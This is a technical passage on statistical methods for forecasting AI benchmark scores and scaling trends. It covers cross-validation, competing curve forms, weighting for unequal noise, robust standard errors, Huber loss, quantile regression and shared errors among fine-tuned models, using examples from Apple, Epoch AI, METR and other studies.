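Cross-validation compares curves without a formula. The forecaster hides some of the models, fits each curve to the rest, and checks how well that curve predicts the hidden scores. Leave-one-out cross-validation hides each model in turn. Cross-validation doesn't require normal errors or equal variances, but the hidden scores need to be independent of the others, and the hidden models should resemble the ones the forecaster wants to predict.

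A random split breaks the second condition when the aim is to extrapolate. In leave-one-out on the nine models, seven of the held-out models fall between smaller and larger models that are still in the fit, so the test mostly measures interpolation. The next table compares the leave-one-out results with the typical prediction error for a new model at x = 26, assuming the true trend is straight and s is 3.

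| Curve | Leave-one-out error, in points | Typical miss at x = 26, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Quadratic | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Cubic | 5.4 | 13.2 |

Leave-one-out makes the quadratic look almost as good as the line, but at x = 26 its typical miss is over 60% larger.

Holding out the largest models is a better test because it resembles the real forecast. Fitted to the seven smallest models, the line misses the eighth and ninth by 3.4 and 1.5 points, and the quadratic misses them by 8.9 and 8.0. But this split leaves only two test scores, and a different draw of noise could reverse the result.

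### Two constants against six

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran this kind of test on their suite of models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. They fitted runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and held out runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. They compared their own two-constant law, −log Q = A/C^α, with the six-constant broken power law and with two-step fits that predict a log-likelihood and then convert it to a score with a line or a logistic curve.

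| Form | Average R² on the fitted runs | Average relative error on larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-constant law | 0.986 | 2.0% |
| Broken power law | 0.993 | 2.7% |
| Two-step, line | 0.943 | 6.7% |
| Two-step, logistic | 0.974 | 6.4% |

A relative error of 2% on a score of 75% is 1.5 points. The broken power law fitted the training runs better but predicted the larger runs worse, as would be expected if some of its constants were fitting noise.

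The results for single benchmarks weaken this conclusion. The study reports errors for 12 benchmarks, but the averages in the table match those of only five, all multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The broken power law had the lower error on three of those five. Its average error was higher because of ARC-Easy, where its error was 7.0% against 2.4%. Without ARC-Easy, its average error would have been 1.6% against 1.9%.

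Over all 12 benchmarks, the average error was 4.7% for the two-constant law and 5.0% for the broken power law, and each had the lower error on six. This is good evidence that the four extra constants did not improve accuracy overall, but only weak evidence that they reduced it. The test set was also small. The study lists only ten runs above the cut-off at its main ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and three of those are repeats of the largest size.

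Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the two forms somewhat differently. They fitted the two-constant law by least squares, using only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. For the broken power law, they kept nearly every run above chance, because the low scores help to locate the floor, and used a Huber loss, which gives less weight to large residuals.

Their experiment with fitted ceilings suggests that such choices matter a lot. On seven benchmarks the fitted ceiling was 1, which gives the same two-constant law as before. Yet the error fell from 13.4% to 6.2% on LBPP, a set of programming problems, and rose from 9.7% to 11.0% on GSM8K. The fitting procedure or the choice of points must have caused these changes, and the change on LBPP was far larger than the 0.2-point average gap between the two forms.

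On other benchmarks, adding the ceiling as a third constant cut the error from 1.9% to 0.3% on PIQA, from 3.7% to 1.0% on HellaSwag, and from 7.3% to 1.3% on WebQS, even though the fitted WebQS ceiling of 0.51 is doubtful. A wrong ceiling can still improve predictions over a factor of seven in compute, because the curve bends by about the right amount over that distance. It would predict poorly for a model with a thousand times the compute.

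The data also constrained the broken power law's constants poorly. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to all of their runs, the break fell at 1.2 to 26 times the compute of the largest run, depending on the benchmark. For GSM8K, the fitted curve levelled off at a score of 152%. The curve can still match the data well because many combinations of its six constants give nearly the same shape over the observed range.

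The study attributes the two-step fits' large errors to mistakes in the first step carrying over into the second. That is probably part of the explanation, but on average these fits also matched the training runs less closely than the direct fits did. Krajewski and colleagues repeated the comparison with other cut-offs and counted a fit as successful if its error was below 10%. The two-constant law needed the least compute to succeed, the broken power law slightly more, and the two-step fits much more.

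*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for using many more constants. It proposes a single form that covers model size, dataset size, training steps and settings such as the learning rate, and reports that this form extrapolates considerably more accurately than simpler ones. It argues partly from theory that knowing an additional relevant quantity can never increase the remaining uncertainty about the score. This is true if the forecaster knows exactly how the score depends on that quantity, but a forecaster who has to estimate the dependence from a few dozen runs also adds variance with each new constant.

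The two results are compatible. Caballero and colleagues' form is for data that vary along several dimensions, where a curve that omits a dimension is badly biased. It also builds in known behaviour, such as a limit at the score of random guessing. A forecaster who has only benchmark scores plotted against compute has much less to estimate constants from.

### Bias without any noise

More data reduces variance but does nothing about bias. Czech and colleagues demonstrated this with the parabola method, a common way to find the best model size for a given amount of compute. The procedure has three steps:

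1. For each of several compute budgets, train models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run costs the same.
2. Fit a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of model size, and take its lowest point as the best size for that budget.
3. Fit a power law through the best sizes to extrapolate to larger budgets.

They simulated the method with five budgets and 15 model sizes per budget, with no noise at all. When the two exponents of the loss formula were equal, the method found the right answer. With the Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, it got the growth rate right but put the best number of tokens 5.1% too low at every budget. (The paper also gives 4.1%, which is the error in the fitted law's intercept, a logarithm.)

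The true curve is steeper on one side of its lowest point than on the other, and a parabola is symmetric. Let w be the natural logarithm of model size relative to the best size. Along a fixed budget, the loss is E plus one term that shrinks like e^(−αw) and one that grows like e^(βw). At the lowest point, the third derivative divided by the second is exactly β − α, so the lopsidedness disappears when the exponents are equal. Least squares accounts for the lopsidedness by sliding the parabola sideways. For 15 evenly spaced sizes centred on the best one, the shift in w is about

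$$\frac{\alpha - \beta}{6} \times 0.68\,h^2$$

where h is the distance from the centre of the grid to its edge. The widest grid in the study went from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it, so h = log 16 = 2.77. The shift is then 0.052, which matches the error of about 5%.

Because the shift grows with h², narrowing the grid reduces it quickly. On a grid from half to twice the best size, h is a quarter as large and the error drops to 0.3%. For a more lopsided loss, with one exponent three times the other, the error is 23% on the widest grid and 1.7% on the narrowest.

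A narrow grid is more sensitive to noise and to being centred in the wrong place. With the same number of noisy runs, making the grid four times narrower makes the noise in the estimated best size about four times larger. When Czech and colleagues centred every grid on three times the true best number of tokens, the narrow grids gave larger errors than the wide ones. In the worst combination of lopsided loss and misplaced grids, the error reached nearly 35%, even on the narrowest grid.

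They also applied the method to points read off a published plot from Meta's Llama 3 study. For a run the size of Llama 3 405B, the parabolas gave a token count about 60% too high compared with a fit of the full loss formula. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. Lopsidedness can't explain most of this, because the waste was only 0.2% in a simulation with a nearly symmetric Llama 3 loss and drifting grids. After they removed budgets with badly centred grids or weak curvature, the two methods nearly agreed.

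So even an almost perfect fit to each curve doesn't guarantee that a quantity derived from the fit is right. Here the three-term parabola fails because it has the wrong shape, and a five-constant formula with the right shape does better.

### A break in a trend over time

Forecasters who plot capability against release date face the same choice of terms, usually when deciding whether the trend has changed pace. A line with one break is the sum of a constant, a multiple of time t, and a multiple of a hinge term that is zero until the break date and then grows in proportion to the time since. Once the break date is fixed, ordinary least squares gives the three weights.

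Epoch AI fitted this form to its capabilities index. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that set a new record when they came out. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest sum of squared residuals. At that date, the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year.

Adding a break to the single line lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, so both criteria favoured the break. Epoch AI converts these gaps into odds-like ratios of 13.5 and 5.7 in favour of the break. But with only 17 points, the small-sample correction would cut the AIC gap from 5.2 to about 1.6 and its ratio from 13.5 to about 2.2.

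Even after this correction, the criteria may still penalize the break date too little. They count it as one ordinary constant, but searching over thousands of dates gives more chances to fit a bend to noise than estimating a single weight does.

Epoch AI also drew 2,000 datasets, each by picking 17 points at random from the original 17, with repeats allowed. The form with the break had the lower AIC in 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%. These shares probably overstate the evidence too, because each dataset has only about 11 different points on average. The rest are copies, which bias both criteria toward the richer form, as the tenfold copies did in the nine-model example.

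In a separate resampling of the full set of models, the 90% interval for the change of pace was a factor of 1.3 to 3.1, and the break date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. An acceleration is therefore plausible, but its size and date are uncertain. A smooth curve that gets steeper over time might also fit, but this analysis didn't include one.

### Eight forms for the same trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) filled that gap by comparing eight forms:

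- a single line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest
- a line with an optional break, which BIC decides on
- a line with an extra logarithmic term
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date

It applied them to four measures: the capabilities index, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, the coding benchmark WeirdML, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI agents. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes people.

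Epoch AI ranked the forms using an expanding window, which properly tests extrapolation, unlike a random split. It fitted each form to the early data, predicted the scores from the following six months, then added one observation to the fitted data and repeated the process. It chose the six-month horizon in advance.

The two separate lines fitted the index, the mathematics measure and the time horizon best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single line fitted WeirdML best, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. On each of the other three measures, several upward-curving forms fitted nearly as well as the best one, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

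The winning form has an advantage that the test can't remove, because analysts had already seen the jump from reasoning models when they split the data that way. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have had this form among the candidates.

The data also came in four versions. Two had one row per day instead of one per model, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. In the first daily version, each day's value was the best score so far. In the second, the values between records were linearly interpolated.

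Both daily versions count the same observation many times. A record that stands for six months fills about 180 rows, while one that is beaten after a week fills seven. Epoch AI fits these rows by unweighted least squares and doesn't describe adjusting the sample size in BIC. The 17 records in the earlier analysis cover four years, or nearly 1,500 days. If the residuals stayed about the same size, using daily rows would raise BIC's penalty per constant from 2.8 to about 7.3 but multiply the weight it gives to a closer fit by roughly 86, so BIC would accept almost any break, however slight.

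Interpolated values between two records also depend on the later record, so a fitting window that ends between them already contains information about the score the fit is supposed to predict.

These problems probably don't change the main result. BIC affects only one of the eight forms, the line with an optional break, and the ranking is based on prediction errors. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with the two versions that have one row per model. To test the ranking's stability on daily data, it removed blocks of neighbouring days, 10% of the series at a time, which partly accounts for the repetition. A break that BIC selects in a daily series is still weak evidence on its own.

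### Four shapes for METR's time horizons

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found even smaller differences in fit between candidate curves. It applies item response theory to METR's tasks and lets their average difficulty rise with the time people need to complete them. Models' ability follows one of four curves over time: a line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-shaped curve that levels off. If ability grows linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially.

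The reanalysis scores each curve by leave-one-out, adding up the log probabilities that it gives to results left out of the fit. The four totals were within about six of one another, and the curves were almost equally well calibrated. Their forecasts were much further apart:

| Ability over time | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
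| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The S-shaped curve almost never reaches either horizon. The line and the quadratic reach the one-month horizon 10 months apart and the 125-year horizon 31 months apart, although they fit the past data almost equally well. A fifth curve, which goes to infinity at a finite date, was even less informative because the data hardly changed that date from the analyst's initial assumption.

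Leave-one-out cross-validation was unlikely to distinguish these curves, since it mostly tests prediction within the observed period, where they nearly coincide. More attempts at the same tasks by the same models wouldn't help much either, because they would make the ability estimates more precise without adding release dates.

METR pointed out in its reply that its records go back to GPT-2 in 2019, but including the early models brought the four scores even closer, to within about three of one another. The older data also have a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

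The kink largely explains why this result and Epoch AI's can both be right. Epoch AI compared forms on data from 2023 onwards, which include the change of pace, while the reanalysis mainly used newer METR results that begin at roughly the kink. There is fairly good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but much weaker evidence on whether it has kept speeding up since.

Each interval in the table is valid only if its curve is correct, so a forecaster who doesn't know which curve is correct should use a range that covers several of the intervals. Even that range would be too narrow, because the reanalysis treats the human completion times as exact, though METR estimated some of them without anyone finishing the task.

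## When some scores are noisier than others

Ordinary least squares weights every score equally, but scores are rarely equally reliable. Some are based on far fewer questions than others, and even on the same questions, a score near 50% is noisier than one near 100%. Statisticians call errors with unequal variances heteroscedastic.

### Where the unequal noise comes from

Part of the noise comes from the finite number of questions. If a model answers m independent questions and gets a fraction Q of them right on average, the standard error of its score is

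$$\mathrm{se}(Q) = \sqrt{\frac{Q(1-Q)}{m}}$$

The binomial standard error of a score on 200 questions is 3.5 percentage points when the score is 50% and 1.5 points when it is 95%. On a 30-problem contest such as AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, it is 9 points at a score of 50%.

Transforming the score changes which models look noisy. To a good approximation, the standard error on the new scale is the old one times the slope of the transform. These are the figures for 200 questions:

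| Expected score | Score, in points | Logit | −log Q | log(−log Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Mid-range scores are the noisiest on the raw scale but the most precise on the logit scale. The noise varies with the score on all four scales.

The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the model's answers. In Miller's example, the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With 200 questions, the choice of questions then contributes a standard error of 2.0 points, and the randomness of the answers contributes 2.9 points. Asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third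 and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

A forecast of scores on this exact benchmark should count only the randomness of the answers, because the next model will face the same questions. If the benchmark stands in for a broader skill, the forecast should also count the randomness from the choice of questions.

Training adds noise that more benchmark questions can't reduce. Suppose repeat runs that differ only in their random seed vary by 0.2 on the logit scale. On an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, that spread is 5 points at a score of 50% and about 1 point at 95%, because the curve is about five times steeper at 50%.

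Published models also differ in post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training run. In an extreme case reported by Zhang and colleagues, one model built on Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 48% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a competition set. The next-best scores among models with the same base were 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues also found that post-training generally raises scores a lot on MATH Level 5 and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but much less on four other benchmarks. The same group of models can therefore have much more widely scattered scores on one benchmark than on another.

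### Does training loss get noisier with compute?

Loss is useful for studying differences in training noise because developers measure it on so much text that sampling error is tiny. Czech and colleagues fitted the loss formula to six collections of training runs, including those from Chinchilla and Llama 3, and compared the spread of the residuals at different compute budgets. They found no strong evidence that the noise varied by budget, and a Levene test (a standard check for unequal variances) gave a high p-value in most of the collections.

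This is only weak evidence of equal noise. Outliers and badly placed runs had already been removed, which would tend to hide differences in spread. The samples were also small, with as few as six runs for some budgets. With two groups of six, a simple variance-ratio test at the usual 5% level detects a difference only if one observed standard deviation is at least about 2.7 times the other.

The result also doesn't carry over to accuracy. As in a two-step fit, the slope of the curve from loss to score determines how far an error in loss moves the score, and that slope is nearly zero at the chance floor. So equal noise in loss becomes unequal noise in scores, and the noise from the questions adds to it.

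### What goes wrong in an ordinary fit

If the model for the mean is correct, an ordinary least-squares fit gives coefficients that are right on average even when the variances are unequal, because the proof that they are unbiased doesn't depend on the variances.

The standard errors do depend on them. The ordinary covariance formula, s²(X'X)⁻¹, relied on every error having the same variance. Without that assumption, and with Ω for the diagonal matrix of the separate variances, the covariance is

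$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat w) = (X'X)^{-1}X'\,\Omega\,X(X'X)^{-1}$$

Ding simulated 5,000 datasets for each of several kinds of error. The usual standard error was accurate when the errors were far from normal but had equal variances, and too small when their variance depended on x.

The usual formula can make a forecast's standard error too small or too large, depending on whether the noisier scores belong to the models that most influence the forecast. Suppose the team tests the six smaller of the nine made-up models on about 500 questions each, but the three largest on only about 100 because they cost more to run. The errors are then roughly 2 points for the small models and 5 for the large ones. For the straight-line forecast at x = 26, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, but the correct figure is 3.7. If the three smallest models had the short tests instead, the formula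 would still give 2.7, but the correct figure would be 2.3.

Ordinary least squares is also no longer guaranteed to be the most precise unbiased linear method, because it weights noisy and reliable scores equally.

### Weighted least squares

Weighted least squares restores the precision. Divide each model's score, and its row of the table X, by the standard deviation of its error. Every error now has a variance of 1, so the ordinary method is the best one for the rescaled table. In terms of the original data, with W for the diagonal matrix of weights 1/variance,

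$$\hat w = (X'WX)^{-1}X'Wy, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat w) = (X'WX)^{-1}$$

In the example with short tests on the large models, weighting reduces the standard error of the forecast at x = 26 from 3.7 points to 2.9. For the nine actual scores, weighting lowers the forecast from 76% to 73%.

The variances have to come from somewhere. Sampling variance alone isn't enough, because models with the same compute would still differ if every test were infinitely long. The weight should therefore be

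$$\frac{1}{t^2 + v_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{\hat Q_i(1-\hat Q_i)}{m_i}$$

where t² is the variance between models and v_i is the sampling variance of model i. A forecaster can estimate both like this:

1. Fit the curve by ordinary least squares.
2. Calculate each v_i from the fitted score. (With the observed score, a model that got 0 out of 100 would have a sampling variance of zero.)
3. Find the t² for which the sum of r_i²/(t² + v_i) equals n − K, where r_i is the residual. If the sum is below n − K even with t² = 0, use zero.
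4. Refit with the new weights, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

Leaving out t², the variance between models, can distort the fit badly. Suppose two models each score 50%, one on 100 questions and the other on 10,000. Their standard errors are 5 points and 0.5 points, so weighting by sampling variance alone gives the second model 100 times the weight of the first. If models also vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, the ratio drops to 3.7. If that standard deviation is 10 points, as it easily can be for published models, the ratio is 1.25 and weighting hardly matters.

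Weights also affect the forecast when the fitted curve has the wrong shape. Suppose the true trend bends, gaining 16 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10^21 FLOP but only 8 points at 10^25. An unweighted straight line through the nine models forecasts 7.3 points too high at x = 26. The weighted line is 10.4 points too high because it mostly follows the small models, where the trend is steeper. Counting both noise and bias, the weighted line forecasts better only if the bend is less than about a third as large. A forecaster who doubts the curve may reasonably prefer equal weights, or even extra weight on the largest models, and accept more noise.

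### Weights from three seeds

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, weight by measured noise. They trained language models to use tools and varied the number of training environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task. For each quantity D they used six settings with three seeds each, so 18 runs per fit. They then fitted

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty, \qquad L = -\log(\text{success rate})$$

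with a weight of one over the squared standard error across the three seeds.

Three seeds per setting are too few to estimate the variances used as weights. With normal noise, a variance estimated from three runs has about a 10% chance of being less than a tenth of the true value, which would give that setting more than ten times its proper weight. With six settings, the chance of this happening at least once is about 45%. Pooling the seed variance across all the settings, or fitting a smooth trend to it, would be safer. Resampling each setting's seeds to get an interval makes the problem worse if the weights are recalculated each time, because one draw in nine picks the same seed three times, which gives a standard error of zero and an infinite weight.

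Weights also have to match the scale of the fit. The algorithm tries many values of L_∞ and fits a straight line to log(L − L_∞) for each. An error in L is larger on that scale when L is close to L_∞, so the standard errors should be divided by L − L_∞. The published algorithm omits this step.

The main result doesn't seem to depend on the weights. When He and colleagues also fitted the curve on the original scale, the exponents moved by no more than 0.006. Fixing L_∞ at 0 or at 0.15 mattered more, since the exponent for environments went from 0.36 to 0.44. Their best evidence is the slopes between neighbouring settings on logarithmic axes, which don't require a fitted curve. These slopes were 0.36 to 0.44 for environments, 0.22 to 0.29 for tasks and 0.08 to 0.14 for attempts. The ranges don't overlap, so more environments gave the steepest improvement whichever runs got the most weight.

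### Fitting the counts of right answers

A benchmark score is a count of right answers, so a forecaster can skip the variance estimates and model the count directly. If model i gets k_i of its m_i questions right and the curve gives it a probability Q(x_i), the binomial log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

$$\sum_i \Big[k_i \log Q(x_i) + (m_i - k_i)\log\big(1 - Q(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

The best curve maximizes this sum. This fit weights each model according to its sampling noise and can include scores of 0% or 100%, where the logit is undefined. It also works with raw multiple-choice scores, provided the curve starts from the chance floor. Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, but a binomial fit can keep them with little added noise.

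However, the likelihood includes only sampling noise from the questions. If the nine made-up models had each answered 5,000 questions, their sampling errors would be 0.5 to 0.7 points, but their scores miss the fitted line by around 3 points. One check is to divide the sum of r_i²/v_i by n − K. The result should be close to 1, but here it is about 20, so the binomial standard errors would be about 4.5 times too small.

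Multiplying the standard errors by the square root of that average corrects their size but does not change the weights. A model with 5,000 questions would still count ten times as much as a similar one with 500, although both probably miss the curve by about the same amount. A beta-binomial model avoids this by letting each model's true probability vary around the curve, much like adding t² to the variances used to compute the weights.

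### Robust standard errors and the wild bootstrap

Another option is to keep the ordinary fit and correct only its standard errors. The sandwich estimator replaces each unknown variance in Ω with that model's squared residual:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}(\hat w) = (X'X)^{-1}X'\,\mathrm{diag}(r_1^2, \dots, r_n^2)\,X(X'X)^{-1}$$

The sandwich estimator is named for the matrix (X'X)⁻¹ on either side of its formula. A single squared residual is a very poor estimate of the variance of its score, but the formula uses only a weighted average of the variances, which the squared residuals estimate accurately when there are many models.

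With few models, the robust standard error is often too small, because the fitted curve bends towards the points that influence it most. Ding lists several corrections. One of them, HC3, uses the leave-one-out residuals, r/(1 − h), and a simulation study from 2000 recommended it. For the nine scores, the standard error of the forecast at x = 26 is 2.2 points with the uncorrected robust formula, 2.5 with the ordinary formula and 3.0 with HC3. A forecaster who switched from the ordinary formula to the uncorrected robust one for safety would therefore report more confidence.

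A big gap between ordinary and robust standard errors can also be a sign of a badly chosen model. In one of Ding's examples, about international aid payments, the robust standard error for one term was about twice the ordinary one. When Ding took the logarithm of the payments, the two kinds of standard error gave similar results.

Robust standard errors don't change the forecast, so they don't help if the curve is wrong. They also cover only the uncertainty in the fitted curve. A prediction interval for one new model must also include the noise at that model's level of compute, so the forecaster has to assume something about how the variance changes with compute.

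The wild bootstrap gets a similar answer by simulation, and it also works for curves that aren't linear in their parameters. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, use it for power laws in training loss. They trained small language models on text and on random walks through networks, and found that loss follows a power law even when the data contain none. Their intervals come from these steps:

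1. Fit the curve and calculate the residuals.
2. Keep every x value, and multiply each residual by +1 or −1 at random.
3. Add the new residuals to the fitted values to make an artificial dataset, and refit the curve to it.
4. Repeat 4,000 times, and read the interval from the spread of the refitted parameters, with a correction for bias and skew.

Each residual stays with its own model, so models with noisy scores still have noisy scores in every artificial dataset. An ordinary residual bootstrap would shuffle the residuals across models and spread the noise evenly.

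For a straight line, this procedure gives the same variance as the uncorrected sandwich estimator, apart from simulation error. For the nine models, the procedure gives 2.2 points, which is too small for the same reason as before. The usual fix is to enlarge each residual according to its leverage before the sign flips. Nine residuals have only 512 possible sign patterns, so most of 4,000 repeats would be duplicates.

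Barkeshli and colleagues warn that their intervals leave out a major source of uncertainty. In nearly all cases, the fitted parameters depended on the range of data they chose to fit. Khatri and colleagues' power-law fits to a reinforcement-learning run also depended on the range chosen. Flipping residuals around one fitted curve can't reveal this dependence.

Unequal noise can also bias the data before anyone fits a curve. Barkeshli and colleagues trained three seeds for each setting and kept the lowest loss. With normal noise, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than the mean. If small models vary more between seeds than large ones, keeping the best run lowers the small models' losses more and makes the trend look too flat. Averaging the seeds would avoid this bias.

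### Huber loss and outliers

Squared errors give a lot of influence to a single bad score, such as one from a model that misunderstood the answer format. The Huber loss limits that influence. It is quadratic for residuals up to a cutoff δ and grows in a straight line beyond it:

$$\rho_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & |r| \le \delta \\ \delta\big(|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\big) & |r| > \delta \end{cases}$$

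Minimising the Huber loss is like weighted least squares in which a model whose residual r is larger in absolute value than the cutoff δ gets δ/|r| times its normal weight. A model with a residual of 4δ, for example, gets a quarter of its normal weight.

How Huber loss treats outliers depends on its cutoff. For their power laws in one variable, Barkeshli and colleagues set the cutoff to 1.48 times the median distance of the observed losses from their median, which reflects the trend as well as the noise. For the nine made-up scores, this rule gives a cutoff of 21 points, while the largest residual is 4, so the fit would be plain least squares. They acknowledge that this happens when the noise is small. Applying the rule to the residuals instead would give a cutoff of 3 points. When they refitted the Chinchilla formula, they followed earlier work and used a cutoff of 0.001, many times smaller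 than the typical residual, so that fit is close to minimising absolute errors. Two fits in the same paper can therefore treat outliers in nearly opposite ways even though both use Huber loss.

When Czech and colleagues switched from a squared-error fit to a Huber fit on the 217 Chinchilla runs, the estimated limit of the loss, E, fell from 1.905 to 1.827, and the exponent for the amount of data fell from 0.459 to 0.408. Taking the logarithm of the loss had lowered that exponent only to 0.443.

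Huber loss has two other weaknesses for forecasters. It protects poorly against an error in the largest model's score, because that score pulls the curve towards itself and leaves a small residual. In the nine-model example, a 4-point error in that score adds only 2.5 points to its residual, which could stay below a 3-point cutoff. A single cutoff also ignores known differences in noise. A 4-point residual is ordinary for a model tested on 100 questions but surprising for a controlled run tested on 5,000, so it is better to divide each residual by its standard deviation before applying the cutoff.

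### Fitting the upper edge instead of the average

When the scatter comes from post-training, the average may not be what a developer wants to know. Many published models are quick experiments or have a specialised purpose, so their average score is a poor guide to what a given amount of compute can achieve. Quantile regression fits a chosen percentile instead. It minimises the pinball loss,

$$\rho_\tau(r) = \max\big(\tau r,\ (\tau - 1)r\big)$$

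where r is the score minus the curve and τ is the percentile as a fraction. With τ = 0.98, a model one point above the curve costs 49 times as much as a model one point below it. Raising the curve slightly saves 0.98 for every model above and costs 0.02 for every model below. The two balance when 2% of the models are above the curve, so the minimum is at the 98th percentile.

Quantile regression doesn't require equal variances or normal errors. If scores spread out as compute grows, the curves for the 50th and 98th percentiles move apart.

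Zhang and colleagues use this kind of fit, with a slightly smoothed pinball loss, to estimate a sigmoid for the upper edge of scores from thousands of post-trained models on six benchmarks. They call the curve a capability boundary and plot it against the log of the compute used to train each base model. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

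They chose the 98th percentile over the best score because the best score depends on the number of attempts. If scores at the same compute are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 10 models will be about 8 points above the average and the best of 1,000 about 16 points above it. The best score would also follow outliers such as the 83% on BBH.

To see whether the boundary lasts, they split the models into four periods from mid-2022 to March 2025, fitted it to one period and tested it on the next. The table adds the pinball loss to the calibration errors from the earlier comparison with a spline, which measure how far the share of newer models under the boundary was from 98%. The figures are averages over three pairs of periods and six benchmarks:

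| Boundary | Calibration error, next period | Pinball loss, next period |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid in log compute | 2.2% | 0.0049 |
| Monotone spline | 2.4% | 0.0049 |
| Separate constant for each compute range | 2.8% | 0.0050 |
| One constant, ignoring compute | 3.6% | 0.0062 |

The calibration errors make the boundaries look better than they are. A useless boundary at 100% for every model would have a calibration error of 2.0%, lower than any of the four, because all the scores would fall below it. The pinball loss is more convincing because it also penalises needlessly high boundaries. Knowing the compute reduces this loss by about a fifth.

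The boundary is least certain for the largest models, where a forecaster would most want to use it. In the last three months of 2024, the data included 156 models built on Llama 3 8B. Among bases with 70 billion parameters or more, only Llama 3.1 70B had at least ten models, with 14. The 98th percentile would usually be above the best of 14 models, so the sigmoid's shape and the smaller models largely determine the boundary at that size.

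On four benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories), the boundary held up from one period to the next. On MATH Level 5 it kept rising, and more newer models than expected beat the old boundary. Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 models missing from the original leaderboard, released up to March 2026. Nearly all the scores on the other benchmarks were still below the old boundaries, but newer models beat the MATH Level 5 boundary, mainly at high compute.

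A separate fit using model size and release date shows how large the drift can be. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated 98th percentile on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which had looked stable over a few months, it rose from 15% to 52% over a few years. Some of that rise may come from training models of the same size on more data, which would appear as an increase in compute in the compute-based boundaries.

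Testing thousands of models is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a procedure that picks the models whose scores would help estimate the sigmoid most precisely, while keeping some at every level of compute. It recovered almost the same boundaries at about 20% of the full testing cost, and on GPQA and MuSR 5% was enough.

Counting models overstates the evidence in all of these fits. In the first three months of 2025, 197 of the models were variants of Llama 3 8B and 185 were variants of Qwen2.5 14B. The models in each group share a single compute value, and any strength or weakness of their base model affects all of their scores.

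## When errors are shared between models

Weighting changes how much each score counts, but it still treats the scores as independent. The tenth fine-tune of one base model adds little to what the first nine showed, because all ten models share much of their error. The fitted curve is still right on average as long as these shared errors are unrelated to compute, but the standard errors are wrong, and usually too small.

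### Families and fine-tunes

Models from one developer usually share training data, architecture and post-training methods. Unusually good data therefore lifts a developer's small, medium and large models above the trend. Fine-tunes of one base model share even more, because they all start from the same pretraining run.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, fine-tuned 20 variants of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with different instruction data, training lengths, random seeds and adapter sizes (an adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed). They tested all 20 on the same 15,361 questions from MMLU and GSM8K and correlated each pair's right and wrong answers. The correlations ran from 0.85 to 0.94, with a median of 0.90. The training choices made little difference to the correlations,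 which were only about 0.02 lower for pairs with different adapter sizes.

The 20 variants form 190 pairs, but each variant appears in 19 of them, so the pairs' correlations are not independent. Yang and Chen therefore left out ordinary standard errors and instead resampled the questions, dropped one variant at a time, and shuffled the training labels.

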